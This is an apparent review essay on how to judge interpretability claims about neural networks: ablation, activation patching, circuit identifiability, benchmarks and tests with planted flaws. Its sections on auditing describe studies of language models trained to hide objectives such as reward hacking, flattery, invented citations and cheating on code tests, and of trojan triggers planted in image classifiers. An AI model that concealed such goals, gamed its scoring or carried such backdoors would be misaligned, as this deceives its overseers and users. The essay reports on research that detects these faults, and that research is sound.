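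An explanation is harder to defend if no person or computer can use it to make predictions, because nobody can check it. Vague wording can cause this problem even when an explanation looks specific. Over 30% of OpenAI's neuron descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". That description seems right whether or not the neuron responds to "pasta", so someone has to decide before the test whether pasta counts.

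Even a heatmap of a single photograph can be used to predict that changing the highlighted area will affect the output more than changing other areas. If people can't use heatmaps to predict the model's output in new cases, then the heatmaps don't teach them how the model works in general, though a particular heatmap may still be right about its own photograph.

A correct prediction also doesn't show that an explanation describes the mechanism. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, workers learned to predict half of the model's exact answers from feedback alone, without seeing anything inside it. A list of patterns in the model's answers might have worked just as well. Such a list would be useful to anyone relying on the model, but it would not explain how the network produced its answers.

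## Intervene on the model, and claim no more than the intervention shows

Researchers can study how a network produces its answers by changing something inside it and seeing what happens to the output. This tests causal claims more directly than top-activating examples do, because the researchers control what changes. The three usual techniques are ablation, activation patching and steering.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation with a fixed value. If unit 143 normally stays near 2, even for photographs of furniture, setting it to zero may put the network in a state it never otherwise enters, and accuracy could fall on all inputs. Researchers therefore often use the unit's average activation, or its activation on some other input.

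Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with landmarks. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps retrieve the locations of landmarks.

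Steering adds a chosen amount to an activation, or to a weighted combination of activations, usually on every input. Each technique would add something different to the claim that unit 143 detects dogs:

| Technique | What a researcher would do | What a clear effect would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Hold the unit at its average on photographs of dogs | The network classifies dogs less well without the unit's normal activity | Whether the unit responds to dogs or to fur |
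| Activation patching | Copy the unit's activation from a dog photograph into a run on a cat photograph | This change in one unit is enough to move the answer towards "dog" | Whether other units could do the same |
| Steering | Raise the unit's activation on every photograph | The unit can be used to control how often the network answers "dog" | Whether the network ever uses the unit that way itself |

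Patching can also give opposite results depending on its direction. Suppose a network's score for "dog" is the larger of unit 143's activation and another unit's, and both are high for dogs and low for cats. Copying unit 143's activation from the dog run into the cat run raises the score. Copying it from the cat run into the dog run does nothing, because the other unit is still high. If the score were the smaller of the two activations, only the second copy would change it. Joshi and colleagues endorse earlier advice to patch in both directions, because the first tests whether a component is enough to produce a behaviour and the second tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

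### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Researchers often want to patch a direction instead of a whole component, because a network may represent a concept as a combination of many neurons. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far the activations in runs A and B extend along it, patching from A into B gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v.$$

Everything at right angles to $v$ stays as it was in run B. The output can change as expected even if the network does not store the concept along $v$. Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network to show how this can happen.

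Their network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden activations, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The output therefore always equals $x$, and all the information travels through $h_3$. The activation $h_1$ also equals $x$ but isn't connected to the output, while $h_2$ is connected but dormant, because it is always zero.

Now suppose we patch along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The hidden activations change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This exactly matches the output of the $x = 5$ run, even though the patch didn't change $h_3$. Along this direction, the two runs differ only in $h_1$, which has no effect on the output. Patching turns that difference into a change in $h_2$, which the network never uses on its own. Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ separately would not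 have changed the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had traced how the model does this. Some attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to pick the other name. A layer of neurons between the two groups of heads seemed to contribute very little.

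The researchers used an optimisation procedure to search that layer for a direction that would make the model favour the wrong name when patched. They measured how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one:

| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer of neurons | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 47% | 4% |
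| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 14% | 0.2% |
| A direction found in the model's main information channel | 141% | 75% |
| The same direction, without the corresponding part | 128% | 63% |

Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it cut the right name's lead by almost half. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers took out the part of the direction that has no influence on the output. If the network were using the rest of the direction, taking out that part should have made no difference. The direction in the main channel kept most of its effect in the same test, and further experiments supported it.

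This illusion is easy to produce because the layer has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers. At least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space therefore don't affect the output, so an optimiser has plenty of unused variation to exploit. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most and then treat that change as confirmation.

One reasonable defence of such directions is that they let researchers predict and control the model's output, and the developers of the search method relied partly on this defence when they replied to the criticism. Makelov and colleagues also concede that a layer could in principle contain two real signals that normally cancel each other out, although they think this is unlikely in so many layers. Someone who only wants to control the model may not care which account is right, but a claim about where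 the model stores information needs the extra test.

### Components that take over

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. Méloux and colleagues describe a finding by McGrath and colleagues (2023), who removed components that seemed causally important in language models and found that the behaviour survived because other components compensated. McGrath and colleagues called this the "hydra effect".

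Ablation can underestimate a unit's contribution when a later unit compensates for the loss. Suppose unit 143 adds 3 points to the network's score for "dog", and a later unit adds nothing while unit 143 is working. When a researcher ablates unit 143, the later unit adds 2.5 points. The score falls by only 0.5, one sixth of what unit 143 had contributed.

Researchers can look for this by recording the other components before and after the ablation. They can also remove several components at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 1,000 units there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

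### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even an intervention that works as intended may leave more than one explanation possible. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available kind of evidence could, in principle, determine it. You can't work out the prices of two items from a receipt that shows only a £10 total, however many copies of the receipt you have. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that can pass the tests researchers have agreed to use.

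In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues checked whether this holds for circuits. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to list every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

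The 85 circuits also had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and a neuron's activations may fit a step in either method.

The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. Although this causal test is demanding, both algorithms they tried passed it perfectly, and they found 159 ways to match them to parts of the network.

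Larger networks generally had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in that experiment had exactly one. Networks that had to learn several logical operations at once had fewer explanations.

These totals partly overstate the disagreement, because a circuit that works perfectly will usually still work after a neuron that does nothing is added, and the researchers counted both versions. Preferring the smallest circuit removes such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that it still left more than one explanation. The networks were also far simpler than any language model. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but nobody can list every circuit in a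 large model.

Having several valid explanations of the same behavior can be harmless or a problem, depending on what they are used for. Physicists lose nothing by having two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. But an auditor might find a circuit that produces dangerous advice and have the developer disable it, without knowing that another circuit can produce the same advice. The model would still be dangerous, even though the auditor described the first circuit accurately.

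### How much circuits change with the data and settings

Researchers can't check every circuit in a real language model, but they can repeat the search for a circuit and see whether they find the same one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated the search in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using three standard tasks. They used a popular family of methods that estimate how much each connection matters on each input, average those estimates across inputs and keep the connections with the highest averages.

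They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections. When they resampled the same dataset 100 times, drawing examples at random with repeats allowed, the average overlap was 0.56, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections. The overlap was higher, at about 0.8, when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

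Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. On a task in which a Llama model must name a year later than a given one, one choice of settings produced a circuit with 28 connections and another a circuit with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Both disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs, so their accuracy gave no reason to prefer either.

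Some of the variation is in the model itself. When the researchers calculated the effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small exactly, the effect still varied widely from input to input, with a standard deviation often about half its mean. With the usual, faster approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The low overlaps are a strong reason to distrust a circuit from a single run, but a much weaker reason to think that no stable circuit exists. They also do not prove that several correct circuits exist. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which more data or a better method might reduce, from non-identifiability, which would remain with unlimited data. Many of their circuits also performed badly, and it is not surprising that two failed searches return different circuits. On the task with Mary and John, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on at least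 69% of inputs.

How researchers compare circuits can matter as much as how they find them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which three quarters of the weights were fixed at zero. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in each model's circuits had an average overlap of 0.67, which suggests that the models used much the same heads.

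But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by taking heads in the order it listed them, so it tended to choose the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, although the circuits and scores were the same.

Other findings from the same experiments were more robust. The ranking of three training conditions by circuit size stayed the same when the researchers repeated the search or represented the attention heads differently. In one of the models with fewer weights, they also ablated the components that appeared only in circuits for proofs that combine several rules. Accuracy on those proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the corresponding single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. This supports the claim that these components matter for combining rules, whether or not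 the circuit is unique.

### The case for studying one example thoroughly

A single neuron or feature can still be very good evidence if researchers examine it with many tests that could each have proved them wrong. Suppose a correct description of a neuron has a 90% chance of passing each test and a wrong one has a 30% chance. Passing one test triples the odds that the description is correct, and passing five independent tests multiplies them by $3^5 = 243$. If the five tests share a flaw that makes them all pass or fail together, passing all five only triples the odds.

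*Curve Detectors*, by Cammarata and colleagues (2020), is probably the best example of this approach. They studied neurons in GoogLeNet that seem to detect curves, mainly one called 3b:379. They split the claim "this neuron detects curves" into parts that could each be false on their own. The neuron must respond to curves themselves, not something that often appears with them. It must also respond to curves of many sizes and colours, and have no important second function. They also claimed that the neurons together cover every orientation.

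| Test of the curve neurons | Result | What it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Generate several feature visualisations and reward differences between them | All show curves | The neuron responds about equally to several unrelated things |
| Sample images from the whole activation range | Clear curves at the top, flatter or flawed ones lower down, and curves facing the other way at the bottom | The pattern exists only in the top images |
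| Trace which neurons in the previous layer caused the activation | They respond to the curve in the image | The neuron detects clocks, which are common among its top images |
| Label over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations | The labels largely match the activation levels | The researcher sees curves only because the neuron is active |
| Rotate images that activate the neurons | As one neuron's response fades, another's rises | Each neuron responds to a particular object |
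| Draw artificial curves | Some raise the activation 24 standard deviations above average, and colour matters little | The neuron relies on the background or texture of photographs |
| Draw angles and gradually round them off | The response grows as the shape becomes more like a curve | Any shape at the right angle will do |

In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went further by working out the curve-detection algorithm from GoogLeNet's weights and rebuilding it as an artificial neural network. They would have been unlikely to manage this if they had only given the neurons an appealing label.

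The artificial drawings are the most convincing of the earlier tests because they separate curves from everything that normally accompanies them. The first and third tests are less independent than they look, since both rely on feature visualisation. Cammarata and colleagues also used the third test, the tracing method, to explain away bad results. Many images that activated the neuron had no curve according to the hand labels, but they used the method to find faint curves in many of these images, and suggested that the neuron detected curves better than the person labeling them. They may be right, but if researchers count disagreements as labeling errors, they can no longer use the labels to refute the description.

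The description also leaves out much of what activates the neuron. Images hand-labeled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total activation. The neuron was active in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and barely visible changes to a drawn curve could alter its response dramatically. These tests mostly examine what activates the neuron. They provide much less evidence about how much GoogLeNet's classifications depend on it, which an ablation would test.

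Bricken and colleagues took a similar approach to their Arabic-script feature, and cite the work on curves as a model. A good description, in their view, should fit both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effects on later parts of the network. They made five checks:

- They measured how much of the text that activated the feature was Arabic script. The high share excludes the possibility that Arabic merely happened to appear in the top examples.
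- They checked how much Arabic script the feature missed. This tests whether the label is too broad, and the missed prefixes show that it was, slightly.
- They examined the feature's effect on the model's predictions and found that it made Arabic characters more likely to come next. This excludes a feature that tracks Arabic but has no suitable effect on the output.
- They compared the feature with individual neurons and found no equivalent. This excludes the possibility that the SAE had only relabeled a neuron.
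- They looked for a similar feature in a second model, trained from a different random start, and found one. This makes it unlikely that the feature was an accident of one training run.

In 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* extended this kind of case study to whole computations. It presented attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the final answer. Because the researchers built the graphs with a simplified replacement for parts of the model, they tested the results by changing features in the original model. For example, the graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas included features for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

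This is much stronger evidence than the graph alone, because the researchers predicted a particular wrong answer and the model gave it. But they reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even the successful studies captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Two audits of causal claims

Two papers from 2026 suggest that interpretability researchers often claim more than their interventions show, but neither measures this precisely. Joshi and colleagues report that 53.5% of claims were worded more strongly than the method behind them supported. That figure came mainly from the language model Claude Opus 4.5, working in an interactive session with some human supervision. When the same model repeated the task from a fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9%.

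The seven models that classified the claims from a fixed prompt agreed less about wording than about methods. All seven agreed on the strength of a claim's wording in only 34% of cases, and their overall agreement fell below the standard the researchers had set in advance. Treating phrases such as "the circuit" as ordinary names for what the researchers found lowers the main figure to 47%. The classification also ignored qualifications, so "may encode" counted as strongly as "encodes".

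The comparisons within the audit may be more useful than the total. Strong wording was as common in the rest of the papers as in their abstracts (about 53% in both), so the limited space in abstracts doesn't explain it. It was more common in papers about circuits (64% on average) than in papers about practical applications (35%). But the researchers didn't choose the papers at random, and only seven were about applications.

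Lin and Liu wanted papers to list the assumptions that their causal conclusions depend on. Anyone who uses activation patching, for example, has to assume that the patch does not switch on a dormant pathway, the assumption that failed in GPT-2 Small. They report that none of the 30 papers they examined had a section devoted to such assumptions.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The two coders classifying the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). In a smaller audit of ten papers, one coder searched the main text and again found no such section, but six of the ten discussed their assumptions to some extent. The paper also makes at least one error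 about the work it criticises. It says that Bricken and colleagues studied features in GPT-2, but they trained their own one-layer model.

When a paper has no section on its assumptions, readers usually have to work out for themselves what could make its causal claims wrong. Such sections are a custom borrowed from economics, so their absence doesn't show that interpretability researchers ignore the issue.

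### Matching a sentence to its evidence

The scale that Joshi and colleagues used is helpful even though their percentages are uncertain. It separates associational, causal and mechanistic claims:

| Level | Evidence | Typical wording | Example for unit 143 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Researchers recorded activations without changing them | "predicts", "activates on", "is decodable from" | The unit is usually more active for photographs of dogs |
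| Causal | They changed activations and measured the average effect | "affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" | Ablating the unit lowers accuracy on dogs |
| Mechanistic | They also tested whether a different mechanism could explain the results | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" | The network recognises dogs by means of this unit |

Suppose that researchers recorded unit 143 on 2,000 photographs, held it at its average value, and then wrote: "Unit 143 encodes the concept of a dog, and the network uses it to recognise dogs." Both halves of the sentence are mechanistic claims, but the experiments reach only the causal level. With invented results, a version that matches the evidence might read:

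> In a set of 2,000 ImageNet photographs, unit 143 was more active on 88% of the dog photographs than on the average photograph without a dog. Holding the unit at its average value lowered accuracy on dogs from 80% to 74% and changed accuracy on other classes by less than one percentage point. We did not test whether the unit responds to dogs or to fur, or whether other units compensate when we hold it fixed.

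The first sentence replaces "encodes" with an association that readers can check. The second replaces "uses it to recognise dogs" with the size of the effect, which shows that the network still classifies most dogs correctly without the unit's normal activity. The last sentence describes two experiments that could strengthen or refute the claim. One uses photographs of dogs with little fur and of furry objects that aren't dogs, and the other is a second ablation that includes the units most likely to take over its role.

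## Compare methods on problems whose answer is known

To judge a method, researchers need to try it on many problems with known answers and compare it with other methods. They can create such problems themselves. A paragraph about unit 143, however carefully worded, isn't enough to judge feature visualisation, the method that led to the name "dog detector".

Researchers can plant a flaw in a network, for example by training it to misbehave when a photograph contains a fork, and see whether an explanation method leads people to the fork. They can also build a network, or a set of artificial activations, whose whole mechanism they chose in advance. Or they can set a practical task, such as making a language model talk about baseball, and check whether the method does better than asking the model to do it.

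Researchers can plant a flaw in an otherwise realistic network, but they then know the answer only for that flaw. If they build the whole network themselves, they know everything about it, but it may work quite differently from one that learned from ordinary data. Testing a method on a practical task requires no special network, but the method can succeed without giving a faithful explanation.

### Twelve planted triggers

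Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve "trojans" in an image classifier trained on ImageNet. A trojan is a flaw that makes the network give a wrong answer, chosen in advance, when a particular trigger appears in the image. The researchers planted them by altering a small fraction of the training data. For instance, they relabeled about one image in 1,500 to teach the network to classify photographs with a fork in them as cicadas.

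Four of the triggers were everyday objects like the fork. Four were small patches, such as a smiley that made the network label any photograph "bullfrog". The other four were visual styles. For example, the network labeled an image "ice cream" if it was redrawn to look like elephant skin. Half of the patches and styles were meant to work on only one kind of image. A strawberry patch made the network label a red wolf "goose", but the researchers trained the network to ignore the patch on other kinds of image.

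They then tested nine methods that synthesise images to show what drives a network towards a given answer. Seven were from earlier research, including four versions of feature visualisation, and two were new. Every method produced 100 images for each trigger, and the researchers kept the ten with the best numerical score, so nobody could pick the images that looked most like the trigger.

A thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. No single method got people above 50% on average, and the best reached 49%. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky. If a share $k$ of the answers came from people who recognised the trigger and the rest were random guesses, then

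$$0.49 = k + \frac{1-k}{8},$$

which gives $k \approx 0.42$. So even with the best method, people probably recognised the trigger less than half the time, and they had a list of options that nobody has when looking for an unknown fault.

The version of feature visualisation based on the Distill article was among the least successful methods. Images of the output neuron for the wrong answer helped more than images of neurons inside the network. None of the methods worked for the styles. Showing people the images from all nine methods gave the best results overall, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

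Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods on an easier task. They supplied images that already contained a patch and measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's location. Most of the methods barely outperformed an edge detector, if at all.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that one entry in a later contest set a new record on the original triggers, although the styles remained unsolved. Entrants also had to find four secret triggers by any method. Two of the five entries found all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and another two found three. The two that found all four compared the tampered network with an ordinary one. This works well for a planted flaw, but someone looking for a natural flaw usually has no flawless copy of the network.

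### Hidden behaviours in language models

In a similar 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a language model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. Three teams found the objective. This shows that such an audit can succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to show which tools work best.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the exercise large enough to compare tools. The researchers chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour into a model in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used two kinds of further training to stop the models confessing, which gave $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models. The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku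 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its trained behaviour. An investigation counted as successful if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target model. It used another language model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. Tools that read or changed the target's activations did worse. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model, and steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have.

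Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this in only one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in eight with an SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of the 16 runs. If the paper had reported only the first two results, readers would have got a much better impression of SAEs than the full results support.

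A poor result may also be partly the investigator's fault. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems. The investigator saw this but kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed up on the feature, so these results reflect both the tool and its user.

### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

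Training on a planted flaw tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the wrong answer, and Casper and colleagues warn that finding that link may be much easier than real debugging. They also chose triggers that the public would recognise. A natural fault might depend on a mixture of texture, lighting and background that has no name, so it could not be listed as a multiple-choice option.

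Language models have a related problem. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, easily interpreted part of its activations. A tendency that develops gradually over the whole of training may be more spread out. Their results also depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. Tools that helped with the easy models often reduced performance on the hard ones.

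The investigator also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether anything is there.

For these reasons, success with planted flaws is only modest evidence that a method will find natural ones. Failure is also hard to interpret. Natural faults differ from planted ones in kind as well as difficulty, so a method that misses an easy planted fault may still find a natural one. For example, heatmaps revealed the source tag in the horse photographs, a fault nobody had planted, because the tag was in images the researchers already had. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly failure on their test should count against a method.

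### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

SAEs have probably been tested this way more than any other recent method. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with simpler methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. In the detection task, a method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

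In the steering task, a method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated requests. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$), and the overall score was

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

or zero if any rating was zero. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore gets nothing.

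| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ask a language model to detect the concept, or to include it | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA | Train a small set of extra weights on examples | Not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learn one direction for both tasks from labeled examples | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | Subtract average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.94 | 0.24 |
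| Linear probe | Train a simple classifier on activations | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Word counts | Train a simple classifier on the words in the text | 0.91 | Not applicable |
| SAE | Use the feature whose label matches the concept | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labeled examples | Use the feature that best detects the concept | 0.92 | 0.16 |

The concepts came from the SAE features' own labels, which should have favoured the SAEs, but the SAEs did worse at detection than counting words. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92 (last row). This suggests that much of the fault was in the features' labels, which a language model had written. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering, though. The linear probe also detected concepts very well but steered badly, so a direction that detects a concept well may not be useful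 for steering.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*. They labeled SAE features with tags from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active on posts tagged "baseball" and rarely on others. With these labels, steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench for several forums but remained behind prompting. The features steered well even when the researchers chose them only by which posts activated them, which is good evidence that the labels described something the model uses.

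The comparison with LoRA is less reliable. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE scores came from new concepts that were apparently easier, since prompting did better on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so their results show that some carefully selected SAE features steer well, but not how well a typical feature does.

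In another test, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*) compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes on the model's activations. They looked at difficult conditions where SAEs might have had an advantage, including little training data, some wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The ordinary probes did better in all three.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) seems to conflict with this result, since it found that a probe on a single SAE feature clearly beat a probe on a single neuron. Both results can be right because the baselines were different. An SAE feature is more informative than one neuron, but an ordinary probe can combine all the neurons, and someone who only wants to detect a concept has no reason to restrict the probe to one.

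Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mainly to compare them with each other, and scored them on eight measures. Developers usually judge a new design by how accurately it rebuilds activations from a given number of active features, but this accuracy did not reliably predict scores on the other measures. "Matryoshka" SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, were slightly worse at rebuilding activations but did best on five of the eight. One of those five measures detects the gaps left in a broad feature, such as "maths", when a more specific one, such as "algebra", takes over part of it.

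### A benchmark for circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods for finding circuits on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. They let $m$ stand for how strongly a model prefers the right answer to an alternative, and defined the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit that behaves exactly like the full network has $f = 1$. Each method had to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and its score was the average distance between $f$ and 1. A method therefore couldn't do well by finding one good circuit at a convenient size. The best overall was a fast approximation to activation patching that adds up its estimates over several steps.

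They also trained a model to use a circuit that they had chosen, so they could check directly which connections each method found. The results did not agree well with the faithfulness scores:

| Method | Finding the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance from full faithfulness in GPT-2 Small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
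| Best approximation overall | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Comparing activations without any intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small but did worse than chance at finding the known circuit in a purpose-built model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that testing connections one at a time may hurt this method, and they also ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. Comparing activations without intervening found the known circuit as well as the best approximation of patching did, but its circuits in GPT-2 Small were much less faithful. Results from one purpose-built model with one circuit can't show whether faithfulness or recovery of the known circuit is the better guide. Several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, so a very faithful circuit may still not be the one the network uses.

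Another part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a single step in a calculation. Adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 does not. If researchers have found where a model stores the carried digit, they can replace its value in the first sum with the value from the second, and the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama 3.1 8B, this worked 54% of the time with directions trained for the purpose, 47% with selected ordinary neurons and 38% with SAE features, averaged over layers and test sets. Across the whole benchmark, SAE features were no better than neurons.

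*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes an open contest on the same benchmark, in which entrants improved on the early results. For circuits, combining several methods helped, as did discarding components whose contributions were unstable. For single steps, entries that allowed nonlinear relationships did substantially better.

### Testing the benchmarks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six of the measures in SAEBench, which he helped create. He reran them on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked their scores during SAE training, and tested those he could on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features.

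Two of the measures failed badly. In the first, researchers start with a probe that confuses profession with gender because it was trained on misleading data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. They switch off the SAE features most linked to gender and see how much of the confusion disappears. In the second, they train a separate probe for each of several professions, switch off the features that matter most to one probe, and check that the others still work.

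When Chanin switched off 500 features at a time, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. He also built a perfect SAE for the artificial activations from their true features. At their standard settings, the gender measure ranked this perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and the professions measure did not correlate with how well an SAE's features matched the true ones.

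Both of these were among the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, so the case for that design is weaker than it looked. The other three measures still support it.

The remaining measures were better but too noisy for fine comparisons. If a score has standard deviation $s$ between runs, estimated from five runs, two single scores must differ by about $2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.9s$ before the difference is reliable. For the standard test of probing with one feature, $s$ was 0.009, so a difference of less than 0.035 could easily be due to chance. When Chanin trained four similar SAEs with three different seeds, several measures ranked a different SAE first for each seed. The most reliable measure was a version of probing based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues, which uses 113 datasets instead of five.

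The artificial activations have limits too, because nobody knows whether features in a real language model are arranged in the same way. A score that ranks artificial SAEs correctly may therefore still go wrong on real ones. The artificial activations are more useful for ruling out bad measures, since a score that places a perfect SAE below flawed ones can't be trusted as a general measure of quality.

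### Whether a method has to be useful

AxBench and AuditBench measure how well methods help people perform a task. Stephen Casper has argued for this engineering view for years and based the test with planted triggers on it. He reasons that if a tool helps people understand a network better, they should be better at debugging it.

Neel Nanda and other researchers at Google DeepMind made a similar shift. In 2025 they reported that SAEs had done poorly on practical tasks, including one related to safety, and gave SAE research a lower priority. That December they set out a "pragmatic vision" for interpretability. They wanted to work on problems that matter for AI safety, try simple methods first, and measure progress on tasks with clear results, rather than try to reverse-engineer whole networks.

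People who value understanding for its own sake can object that these contests measure the wrong thing. Prompting won the steering contest, and the best tool in the auditing contest worked without looking inside the model. Both are useful, but neither reveals how a network produces its answers. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with SAEs "controlled damage" to the model. They don't expect it to replace prompting in products, but they think it can reassure researchers that a feature's label is correct.

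Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, has answered sceptics differently, arguing that interpretability has already improved models. AxBench provides some support for this. It includes LoReFT, a training method that edits a model's activations and draws on interpretability research about interventions. LoReFT averaged 0.74 on steering, compared with 0.62 for LoRA, though prompting beat both. A better training method is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone's explanation of a particular model is correct.

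Authors who say their method will help people audit or control models should compare it with prompting and other simple alternatives, because a developer will use whatever works best. Such comparisons measure usefulness, which is a poor standard for claims about how a network works, since a correct account of how a model carries a digit when adding numbers may have no practical use. Networks with known mechanisms are a better test of those claims, though there are still few of them and they are simpler than real models.

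### Running the code behind a paper

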